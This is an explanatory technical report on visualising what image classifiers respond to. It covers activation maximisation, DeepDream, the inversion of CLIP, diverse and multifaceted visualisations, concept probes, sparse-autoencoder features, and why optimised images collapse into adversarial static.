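# Visualising what image classifiers respond to: activation maximisation, DeepDream and the inversion of CLIP

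## What it means to run an image classifier in reverse

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "banana" or "school bus". Activation maximisation works in reverse, using the network to produce a picture. A researcher picks a part of the network, keeps all the weights fixed, and changes a picture in small steps so that the part responds more and more strongly. The resulting picture is evidence about what that part detects. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) describes a variant called DeepDream, which Google engineers used to turn clouds into birds. In more recent variants, the researcher changes the picture to match a whole sentence.

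The approach has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, opens with this experiment. The obvious way to repeat it on a network is to run a large photo collection through the network and keep the photos that most excite a given part. But the collection may not contain the most informative images, and if a photo of a bird on a branch excites that part, we can't tell whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. Building an image from scratch eases both problems but introduces others.

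### From pixels to probabilities

A colour photograph enters the network as an array of numbers, three (red, green and blue) for each pixel. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, that makes 150,528 numbers. The first layer of a convolutional network holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the pixel values under them and adds up the products to get the filter's response at that position. It then usually replaces negative responses with zero. The responses of one filter at all positions form a channel, and the next layer's filters run over these channels much as the first layer's ran over red, green and blue. Some layers also pool, keeping only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, so each remaining position covers a bigger piece of the picture. A unit is any part of the network whose response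 is a single number, whether one neuron (a filter at one position) or a whole channel taken together.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used a typical early image classifier. It had five convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 256 in each of the others, followed by fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from all the outputs of the layer before. The last layer had 1,000 outputs, one for each class in the ImageNet challenge. They trained the network on 1.2 million labelled images, and its top-ranked class was wrong for 39.7% of the validation images. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe the early layers of such networks as responding to edges and corners, the middle layers to shapes or components such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to entire buildings or trees.

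The 1,000 raw output scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: with $S_c$ for the logit of class $c$,

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}.$$

A picture that maximises a class's probability need not maximise its logit, because the probability also depends on the other classes' logits. If three classes have logits of 5, 3 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 88%, 12% and just under 1%. Lowering the second logit to 0 raises the first class's probability to about 99%, although its own logit is still 5.

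A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches (32 × 32 pixels in ViT-B/32, which gives 49 patches at the usual input size), turns each patch into a vector, and adds a vector called the class token, which belongs to no patch. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each vector with a weighted mix of all of them. The first layer can therefore combine information from opposite corners of the image, whereas a first-layer convolutional filter covers only a few neighbouring pixels. The output layer then typically computes the logits from the final class token. For visualisation, the main difference is in the available targets. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), a pathology study that applies these methods to transformers, lists the full output of a layer, a single token and a class logit.

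### The gradient with respect to the image

Both kinds of network are, near enough, differentiable from end to end, so a computer can work out how any response changes when any number feeding into it changes. Training uses this to adjust the weights. For a fixed batch of images $x$ it measures the error $L$ and moves the weights $\theta$ a small step $\eta$ downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L(\theta, x)}{\partial \theta}.$$

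Activation maximisation freezes $\theta$ and moves the image uphill on the response $a$ of the chosen unit:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(\theta, x)}{\partial x}.$$

The gradient in the second formula has the same shape as the image. It gives the change of colour at each pixel that would raise the response (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, 2016). Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes this gradient by continuing one step further, to the pixels.

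If a score were a weighted sum of the pixels, $w^\top x + b$, its gradient would be $w$ for every image and would not need recomputing. The best image of a given norm would be $w$ itself, scaled to that norm. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which introduced activation maximisation, points out that this is true of a first-layer unit, whose preferred input is its own filter. Deeper in the network, the gradient depends on the current image and is a good guide only near it, so the procedure takes a small step, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the response stops growing or a set number of steps has passed.

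### The general problem

Nearly everything in the field is a version of one optimisation problem:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\,\text{target}(f(x)) - \text{penalty}(x)\,\big].$$

Here $x$ ranges over all possible images of the right size, almost none of which show anything recognisable. The function $f$ is the network with its weights frozen, and $f(x)$ stands for everything it computes from $x$, including the internal activations and the final scores. The target reduces $f(x)$ to a single number to increase, such as one neuron's response, a channel's average or a logit. The penalty is large for images that don't resemble photographs. The result $x^*$ is the image with the best balance between a high target and a low penalty.

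Simonyan and colleagues used the logit $S_c(x)$ as the target and $\lambda\|x\|_2^2$, the sum of the squared pixel values times a constant, as the penalty. Erhan and colleagues fixed the image's norm instead of adding a penalty, rescaling the image after every step to the average norm of the training data.

Gradient ascent may not find the true arg max, because a deep unit's response has more than one peak and the search may stop at a lower one. Erhan and colleagues tested for this by starting from nine different random images, and to their surprise most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Their networks were small, trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12-pixel patches of natural images, but Nguyen and colleagues describe the same tendency in later work. It is something of a problem there, because a unit may respond to several quite different kinds of picture while the search keeps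 returning one kind.

Nguyen and colleagues factor the joint probability of an image $x$ and a label $y$ as $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. The logarithm of this, $\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$, has the same form as the problem above. The first term corresponds to the target, and the second, with its sign reversed, to the penalty. The match is exact only if the target is a log-probability. With a raw logit, it is an analogy. The penalty is needed because a discriminative network, one trained to tell inputs apart, learns only $p(y \mid x)$ and not $p(x)$, the probability of the image occurring at all. Without the penalty, the search can end in high-frequency noise, which the network classifies as "bell pepper" in one of the survey's examples.

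### Three tasks called inversion

Researchers use "inversion" for at least three tasks. Activation maximisation is often called class inversion when the target is an output class, as in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues, 2024). The method searches for any image that raises the class score, and there is no original image to recover.

Representation inversion does begin with an original. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, feed a photograph $x_0$ to the network, record the activations $\Phi_0$ at some layer, throw the photograph away, and look for an image whose activations match. Their measure of mismatch is

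$$\frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2},$$

and putting a minus sign in front of it gives a target for the general problem. The interest lies in the differences between the reconstruction and the photograph. Many images share the same activations, and whatever varies among them is information that the layer has discarded. Activation maximisation offers no such comparison, which makes its pictures harder to check.

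The third job is a privacy attack. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods that use access to a trained model to reconstruct its training examples or infer sensitive facts about them. The attacker wants a particular person's data and succeeds by recovering it accurately. This is a separate subject with its own literature, and the rest of this report does not use "inversion" in this sense.

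### CLIP, a classifier whose labels are sentences

A classifier with 1,000 outputs allows 1,000 class inversions. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, lifts that limit. It consists of two encoders. One turns an image into a vector, its embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. The two are compared by cosine similarity,

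$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Their lengths drop out.

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ such pairs and computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$, an $N \times N$ table with the true pairs on the diagonal. Every row then becomes a small classification problem, in which softmax over the $N$ captions should put its probability on the one that came with the image. Every column poses the same problem with the roles swapped. The loss averages the two:

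$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

Lowering the loss pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. With the paper's batch size of 32,768, each image is compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The temperature $\tau$, which is also learned during training, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. At its starting value of 0.07, a caption whose cosine similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than another's gets about four times the probability. At the sharpest setting allowed in the paper, $1/\tau = 100$, it gets about 22,000 times the probability.

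This procedure trains CLIP to choose among candidates rather than to generate pictures or captions, so CLIP counts as discriminative. Radford and colleagues had first tried training a model to predict the words of each caption. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that ignored word order, and switching that baseline to the matching task made it another four times as efficient. After training, one can build a classifier from CLIP by embedding a list of class names and picking the one closest to the image. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) notes that the text embeddings then serve as the classifier's weights. A sentence's cosine similarity to an image therefore acts as a logit and can be used directly as the target in the general problem.

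The word "discriminative" describes how a network learned, not what its weights contain. Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote in 2015 that networks trained to discriminate hold quite a bit of the information needed to generate images. Fort and Whitaker (2025) go further in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, using CLIP to challenge the division between discriminative and generative models. How far they are right depends on how much of a finished picture comes from CLIP and how much from the constraints on the search.

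### Feature visualisation and attribution

The gradient with respect to the image can also be used to make a saliency map, which is bright where a small change to a photograph would affect a class score most. Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of one class score at a real photograph, then set the brightness of each pixel in the map to the size of the gradient there, using the largest of the three colour values. This takes a single backward pass and doesn't change the photograph.

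Saliency maps are a form of attribution, which explains one response to one image. Zeiler and Fergus used another form in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering parts of a picture and recording how the classifier's output changed. Feature visualisation shows what a unit responds to in general. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert make this distinction in *Feature Visualization* (2017), and warn that earlier papers had also used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

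A saliency map for a photo of a dog may highlight the ears. It can't show whether a patch of fur without a dog would score just as well, because the photo contains no such patch. An image optimised for "dog" might show that, but it can't show whether fur decided the prediction for this photo.

### Chronology

- June 2009: Erhan and colleagues introduce activation maximisation.
- November 2013: Zeiler and Fergus trace responses back to the image with a "deconvolutional" network.
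- December 2013: Simonyan and colleagues apply activation maximisation to the classes of an ImageNet classifier.
- December 2013: Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples.
- 2014: Mahendran and Vedaldi invert the internal representations of convolutional networks.
- June 2015: Yosinski and colleagues release a visualisation toolbox with *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015).
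- June 2015: Mordvintsev and colleagues publish the technique that becomes known as DeepDream.
- December 2015: Mahendran and Vedaldi put inversion and activation maximisation into one framework.
- 2016: Nguyen and colleagues search through the inputs of an image generator in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016).
- November 2017: Olah and colleagues compare targets and image priors in *Feature Visualization*.
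- 2020: Yin and colleagues' DeepInversion draws on statistics stored inside the classifier.
- 2021: Radford and colleagues release CLIP.
- June 2023: *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) questions the reliability of feature visualisations.
- March 2024: Kazemi and colleagues invert CLIP from text prompts.
- February 2025: Fort and Whitaker invert CLIP at many image resolutions at once.
- May 2025: D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues post *Implicit Inversion turns CLIP into a Decoder* (2025), which appears at the ICLR conference in 2026.
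- May 2026: *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes EnergyDPS, a new method for visualising internal units.
- August 2026: Asperti uses inversion as a probe in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026).

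## Choosing what the image should excite

### From unlabelled units to named classes

Erhan and colleagues studied deep belief nets and stacked denoising autoencoders. Both learn from unlabelled images, one layer at a time, so the researchers had no labels showing what any unit did. A deep belief net learns a probability distribution over its inputs, so it can also generate new ones. A denoising autoencoder learns to restore an image from a corrupted copy. The researchers trained these networks on 2.5 million handwritten digits, made by randomly distorting real ones, and 100,000 small patches of natural scenes.

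To visualise a unit in the second or third layer, they started with an image of random noise and used gradient ascent to increase the unit's total input, the weighted sum it receives before a sigmoid function maps it to a value between 0 and 1. They repeated this from nine random starts and kept the image with the highest activation. They then tested each unit's image on all the other units. The strongest response to an image mostly came from the unit it was made for, which is some evidence that the images show something specific.

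Some third-layer units in the digit networks responded most strongly to shapes resembling rough digits. On natural scenes, second-layer units in the deep belief net responded most strongly to gratings, and some units in the autoencoder to corners. With larger patches of 20 × 20 pixels, different starting points no longer led to a single pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked so well because their data were simple.

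The deep belief net also allowed an alternative method, fixing a unit at 1 and letting the network generate matching images. These looked like whole digits, whereas activation maximisation tended to produce parts of images. Erhan and colleagues thought the parts might show more accurately what the unit responds to, since all the other units also shape a generated digit.

Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a network trained with labels, which made choosing a target easier because they could pick a class and maximise its score. Le and colleagues, whose network was unsupervised, had needed a separate set of labelled images to find out which neuron responded to a given class. Simonyan and colleagues started from an all-zero image, which is the average photograph in their zero-centred data, and added the average back at the end. The results were recognisable but crowded,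 with several aspects of a class in one picture. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* lists the typical faults of such images, including several ostrich heads without bodies.

### What each target shows

Let $a[p,q,z]$ be the response of channel $z$ at row $p$ and column $q$ of some layer, and let $\mathbf{a}$ be all the layer's responses in one long vector. *Feature Visualization* lists the first five targets below. The sixth includes the first two as special cases, because particular choices of the vector $v$ give a single neuron or a whole channel.

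| Target | Formula | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | $a[p,q,z]$ | What a filter responds to at one position |
| Channel | $\sum_{p,q} a[p,q,z]$ | What a filter responds to across the whole image |
| Layer | $\sum_{p,q,z} a[p,q,z]^2$ | Whatever the layer already responds to, made stronger |
| Logit | $S_c$ | What counts as evidence for class $c$ |
| Probability | $P_c$ | What favours class $c$ over all the other classes |
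| Direction | $v \cdot \mathbf{a}$ | What a chosen combination of neurons responds to |

Optimising an image for one neuron can give a different picture from optimising it for the neuron's whole channel, even though a convolutional filter has the same weights everywhere. *Feature Visualization* uses the channel for most of its pictures. The channel target rewards a pattern at every position at once, so the search tends to cover the image with copies of it. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, found that this can hide what a filter detects. One unit in VGG-19, a 19-layer classifier, responded most strongly to a circle at the upper right with rays pointing to the lower left. When they optimised a larger image so that every crop of it would excite the unit, which is close to using the channel target,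 they got a field of slanted edges with no circle.

The layer target doesn't single out any particular feature. The gradient of $a^2$ is proportional to $a$, so it pushes hardest on the strongest responses. DeepDream uses this target to exaggerate what a network detects in an existing photograph.

Vision transformers have no convolutional channels in their later layers, so Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, instead take one coordinate of the token vectors and combine it across all the tokens. They compared three convolutional networks with the transformer ViT-B/16, using both logits and channels as targets. For the "ladybug" logit, the images from all four networks showed red and black spots. Images from MobileNet, the smallest network, tended to repeat a small motif many times, while the transformer's were more diffuse and lacked clear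 boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the diffuseness to attention, but this is a guess because they tested only one transformer.

### Logit or probability

Simonyan and colleagues maximised a class's logit rather than its probability because a search can also raise the probability by lowering the logits of other classes. Suppose three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.665. If a change to the image raises the first logit to 3, the probability rises to 0.844. It rises by the same amount if the change instead lowers the other two logits by 1, to 0 and −1, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. So we can't tell from the probability whether the new image contains more evidence for the class or less evidence for the others.

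The gradient has the same problem:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets is the gradient of the logit. The sum is the average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by their current probabilities, and subtracting it pushes the image away from classes that have high probabilities. In the example, the probability grows at a rate of 0.223 per unit as the first logit rises, 0.163 as the second falls and 0.060 as the third falls. The last two rates add up to 0.223, so for small changes too, lowering both rival logits by the same amount increases the probability as much as raising the class's own logit by that amount.

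In practice, the logit seems to give better pictures. Simonyan and colleagues tried the probability and found the results "not visually prominent", and *Feature Visualization* reports the same preference. It also mentions another possible reason: the softmax function may be hard to optimise through. The factor $P_c$ in front of the brackets makes this plausible. If a search begins with 1,000 equally likely classes, $P_c$ is 0.001, and the gradient is tiny. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes this factor, but Olah and colleagues tried that and it seemed no better than maximising the probability itself. This counts somewhat against the optimisation explanation, although they give no measurements.

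Raising a class's logit doesn't always make the class more probable, because an image that raises all 1,000 logits by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged. A high logit also doesn't guarantee that the network ranks the class first. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* includes two images made to excite the "grocery store" logit. The network's top label is "custard apple" for one and "fig" for the other, with "grocery store" second for both. These labels are understandable because many of the training photographs labelled "grocery store" show rows of fruit.

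The better target therefore depends on what one wants to know. The logit is the natural choice for finding out what a class looks like to the network. The probability makes sense for finding out what separates two similar breeds of dog, because it takes the rival breed into account. *Feature Visualization* adds that the probability can be a very principled target when a generative model keeps the search among realistic images.

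### When one image misleads

Even with the right target, a single image can give the wrong idea of what a unit responds to. For one unit in *Feature Visualization*, the search produced a picture with two eyes and downward curves, apparently the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues ran the search to produce several different images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed that the unit responds to this texture, and they included a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

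*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* produces different images by changing where the search begins. For a class such as "bell pepper", Nguyen and colleagues run about 1,300 training photographs through a network similar to AlexNet and record the 4,096 activations of its last hidden layer. They reduce each set of activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, then to a point on a plane with t-SNE, a method that puts similar items close together. They cluster the points into ten groups, average the 15 photographs nearest each group's centre, and start gradient ascent from each blurred average instead of from noise.

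The ten pepper images include one red pepper on a white background, several yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. The "movie theater" images show rows of seats indoors and facades by day and night, and the "bow tie" images include cats wearing bow ties. Hidden units have no labelled photographs, so for each unit the method clusters the 1,000 photographs or patches from a validation set of 50,000 images that excite it most. Units in the first two layers showed no noticeable facets. From the third layer up, the facets grew more distinct, differing at first in pose and colour and, in later layers, in the kind of object.

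Nguyen and colleagues studied how the starting image affects the result by beginning from blends of two training photographs from different groups. The search usually settled on one type of image or the other, and it redrew details such as the number of ostriches rather than just sharpening the edges of the starting photograph. The results didn't always match the starting images. A stuffed pepper and a cut-open pepper both turned into whole ones, and for one hidden unit, a photocopier and a truck both turned into something like a yellow dog. An image of a fish on grass, optimised for "fishing reel", gained more fish and no reel, which suggests that fish alone count as evidence for the class.

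So the starting point guides the search but doesn't determine the result. Still, the method can only start from facets that appear in the photographs, and someone has to choose the number of groups. *Feature Visualization* describes the method's success as limited.

Cadena and colleagues showed that the problem also affects early layers, using an example from the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes of one orientation in one position, while a complex cell responds to the same stripes wherever they fall, so shifting them (changing their phase) makes little difference. In a realistic model of a complex cell, the response stays above 80% of its maximum at every phase but is slightly higher at one. Gradient ascent tends to find that phase and return a single patch of stripes, just as it would for a simple cell. The image correctly shows a pattern that excites the complex cell, but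 not the cell's main property, which is its tolerance to changes in phase.

Their solution is to optimise a batch of images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ together:

$$\sum_i a(x_i) + \alpha\sum_i \log P(x_i) + \lambda\,\min_{i \neq j}\, d(x_i, x_j).$$

The first term rewards strong responses. The second favours natural-looking patches, using the likelihood $P$ that a separate generative model assigns to the image. The third rewards a larger distance $d$ between the two most similar images in the batch, measured in the activations of the preceding layer.

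The minimum difference matters here because the average doesn't distinguish a batch with duplicates from one that covers the full range. If two patches of stripes have a phase of 0° and two have a phase of 180°, the average difference over the six pairs is 120°. The average is also 120° for four patches spread evenly at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The minimum is 0° for the first batch and 90° for the second.

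For each unit in VGG-19, Cadena and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$ that kept the average response above 90% of the maximum. In one of the middle layers, the closest two images for each unit were then at least twice as far apart as before, and up to 100 times as far apart for some units. Units in a copy of the network with random weights tolerated much less variation between images, so the network must have learned this tolerance. Some units responded to a texture in any position, while others responded to a shape in a particular place, even if it was slightly deformed. The early layers of ResNet-50, a network trained on the same task, had far fewer of the texture units. Ordinary activation maximisation would have missed this difference.

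*Feature Visualization* also optimises several images together, but compares them in another way. For each image it computes a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels $i$ and $j$ responds in the same places:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p,q} a[p,q,i]\; a[p,q,j].$$

It then writes out the entries of the matrix for image $m$ as one long vector $g_m$, and adds to the target

$$-\sum_{m \neq m'} \cos(g_m, g_{m'}).$$

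Because of the minus sign, this term rises as the images become less alike.

Suppose a layer has two channels, and both respond with strength 1 at the left edge of an image. All four entries of $G$ are then 1. Moving both responses to the right edge leaves $G$ unchanged, so the search gains nothing by shifting a pattern. If one channel responds at the left and the other at the right, the off-diagonal entries drop to 0, and the similarity to the first image falls from 1 to about 0.71. The term therefore rewards new combinations of features. Cadena and colleagues' distance depends on position, so it is better suited to finding units that still respond when a pattern shifts.

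Pushing the images to differ has side effects. Olah and colleagues saw unrelated details such as eyes appear, and they couldn't get clean, separate images of footballs, golf balls and tennis balls for a unit that responds to balls. More troublingly, the diversity term produced images of cats, foxes and cars for unit 55 of layer mixed4e. No obvious property connects a fox's face to the body of a car, whereas fur could explain a unit that responds to dog heads and a spoon.

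### Neurons or directions

Single neurons may be the wrong target. A layer's responses define a space with one axis per neuron, and a feature could lie along any direction $v$ in that space. With $n$ axes, at most $n$ directions can be at right angles, but exponentially many can be nearly so. In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed that networks use such directions to store more features than they have neurons, an idea known as superposition. If so, a neuron may contribute to several unrelated features, and an image optimised to excite it will mix them.

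Early evidence was mixed on whether single neurons are more meaningful than random directions. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random directions seemed just as meaningful, but Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found that neurons were interpretable more often. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues reported that, in their experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons. They also showed that directions can combine sensibly, as when adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic. However, they picked their examples of random directions by hand and said they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful ones.

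Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the best-known cases. One is a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars in InceptionV1, the network studied in *Feature Visualization*. Cammarata blames the messiness of the network's late layers mainly on flaws in its architecture, made worse by weak tools. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and people can differ on which neurons are easy to interpret. If the hypothesis is right, the unit for cats, foxes and cars reflects one old architecture more than neural networks in general, and single neurons are reasonable targets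 in newer networks.

Activation maximisation shows what makes a unit fire, but not what the unit adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both in language models, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Many neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but in the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The same distinction should apply to image models, where a unit with a baffling picture might still have a clear role in the layers after it.

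Even if every neuron has a clear picture, one picture may cover very little of what a large model computes. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the chosen parts of each layer of a language model, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models and found that larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

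### Sparse-autoencoder features and concept vectors

Anyone who prefers directions to neurons has to find them first. One approach is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of features, with only a few active for any input. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained one on the 512 outputs of the last pooling layer of ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier that Flovik had fine-tuned on ten ImageNet classes. The encoder is a single linear layer, so the activation of feature $l$ is

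$$\phi_l(x) = w_l \cdot \mathbf{a}(x) + b_l.$$

Maximising it is the direction target from the table, with $w_l$ as the direction and a constant added.

To find the main feature of a class, Flovik averages each feature's activation over the images of that class and takes the feature with the largest absolute average. That average can be negative, in which case the feature would need minimising rather than maximising. For "golf ball", the search turned noise into round shapes and then into objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture.

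Flovik visualised the "church" feature and also scaled down the classifier weights tied to it. Accuracy on churches fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the other classes barely changed. This is evidence that the classifier depends on the feature, and an optimised image can't provide such evidence. Similar edits worked on a vision transformer.

With only ten very different classes, however, most main features correspond to a single class, so a picture of the "golf ball" feature may add little to a picture of the "golf ball" logit. A feature that responds to towers, in both churches and old petrol pumps, would make a more interesting target, but Flovik illustrates it with photographs. Retraining the autoencoder can also produce a different set of features, although the effects of the edits stayed consistent.

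Researchers can also start with a concept, such as a car, and look for its direction in the network's activations. They record the activations for images with and without a car, then train a linear classifier (a probe) to separate the two groups. The probe's weights form a concept vector. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show in *Probing the Probes* that a probe's high accuracy doesn't prove that its vector represents the concept, although many papers treat it as proof. Activation maximisation helped them see why.

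Researchers trained probes for 148 kinds of object on activations from a late layer of ResNet-50, with 50 positive and 50 negative images each. With so many activations and so few images, every probe separated its training data perfectly. On new images the average accuracy was 81%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then collected images that a probe had wrongly classified as containing the object, and trained a second probe to detect those. The training images for the second "car" probe, for example, contained no cars. On average, the second probes still reached 74% accuracy on the original task, and their vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.62 to those of the original probes. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which are often found in similar rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44.

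To see what the vectors had picked up, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues maximised

$$\frac{\mathbf{a}(x)\cdot v}{\|\mathbf{a}(x)\|}.$$

Dividing by the length of the activation vector means that the search can't succeed just by making every response larger. The image for the ordinary "car" vector contained vegetation and pieces of road, and so did the image for the vector trained without cars. They then subtracted the part that the two vectors shared:

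$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{car}} - (v_{\text{false}} \cdot v_{\text{car}})\, v_{\text{false}}.$$

At the average similarity of 0.62, this leaves a vector with about 78% of its original length. In the new image for "car", the road and vegetation were much less prominent.

Another remedy was to train the probe on outlines of the object, so that it had to respond where the object was. Images for the resulting vectors showed boats with less water, cars with less road, and horses with less grass or hay. The earlier probes could use any direction that separated 50 images from 50 others, and the presence of a road was enough to separate the cars. The background in the earlier images is therefore a fault of the probes, and doesn't show that ResNet-50 itself classifies cars by the road beneath them.

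The optimised images didn't reveal every such shortcut. The probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the photograph, possibly as a test for sky. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found this by mapping which parts of a photograph the probe's evidence came from, and report that other visualisation methods don't easily detect it.

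## Keeping the optimised image from turning into noise

Even with a well-chosen target, gradient ascent on raw pixels tends to produce fine coloured static. This static is an adversarial pattern that means nothing to people but strongly activates the network. According to *Feature Visualization*, a long enough search brings out some of what the unit detects, but the static still dominates, even with a carefully tuned step size. This is why so many papers on activation maximisation propose a new way of constraining the image.

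### Why static excites a network

Take a unit whose response is a weighted sum of its inputs, $w^\top x$. Change every input by a small amount $\epsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where its weight is negative. All the changes then help, and the response grows by

$$\epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the mean absolute weight and $n$ the number of inputs. For a 224 × 224 colour image, $n$ is 150,528. If $m$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.01, the response grows by about 15. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is less than three of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file, so a person would hardly notice it. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, they typically move the response by only about 0.04.

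In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that small changes to an image can fool deep networks because the networks behave almost linearly. Others had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. To test the idea, the researchers attacked a purely linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that most increased the classifier's error. Deep networks aren't linear, but many of their components are nearly linear because that makes them easier to train. The same one-step attack made a nonlinear digit classifier misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

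A linear unit's preferred input is its own weight pattern, so if that pattern looks like static, static is the correct result. But photographs almost never contain that pattern, so we learn little from it about what the unit does in ordinary use.

The sum doesn't explain why the static is so fine-grained. This seems to be partly because many layers shrink their input, either by moving the filter several pixels at a time (a strided convolution) or by pooling. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time. Every second pixel falls under two positions of the filter, and the pixels in between fall under one. With equal weights and equal gradients from above, the pixels receive gradients in the pattern 2, 1, 2, 1. In two dimensions the values are 4, 2 and 1, which form a checkerboard. Max pooling over 2 × 2 blocks makes the gradient even more uneven, since it passes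 the gradient to only one position in four. Each ascent step adds some of this grid to the image. Olah and colleagues consider this an important part of the explanation, but say that they don't fully understand the patterns.

### Adversarial examples and fooling images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from photographs that a network classified correctly. For a photograph $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce the wrong label:

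$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r) = l,\quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

The second condition keeps every pixel within the valid range. The problem could only be solved approximately, but the method succeeded for every image tried. It made AlexNet, a well-known convolutional classifier of the time, label a series of photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two brightness levels.

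Their tests on handwritten digits support the arithmetic above. Distortions of about 0.06 per pixel, computed for one small network, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, yet accuracy was still 51%. Some of the distorted digits were also misclassified by networks trained on different images, so the effect of the distortions doesn't depend entirely on one network's quirks.

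A year later, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) worked without a photograph and asked how confident a classifier could be about an image that people don't recognise. They made most of their images with an evolutionary algorithm, which kept the best image so far for each class, mutated images at random, and replaced the current best whenever a mutant scored higher. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced unrecognisable images that LeNet, a digit classifier, labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

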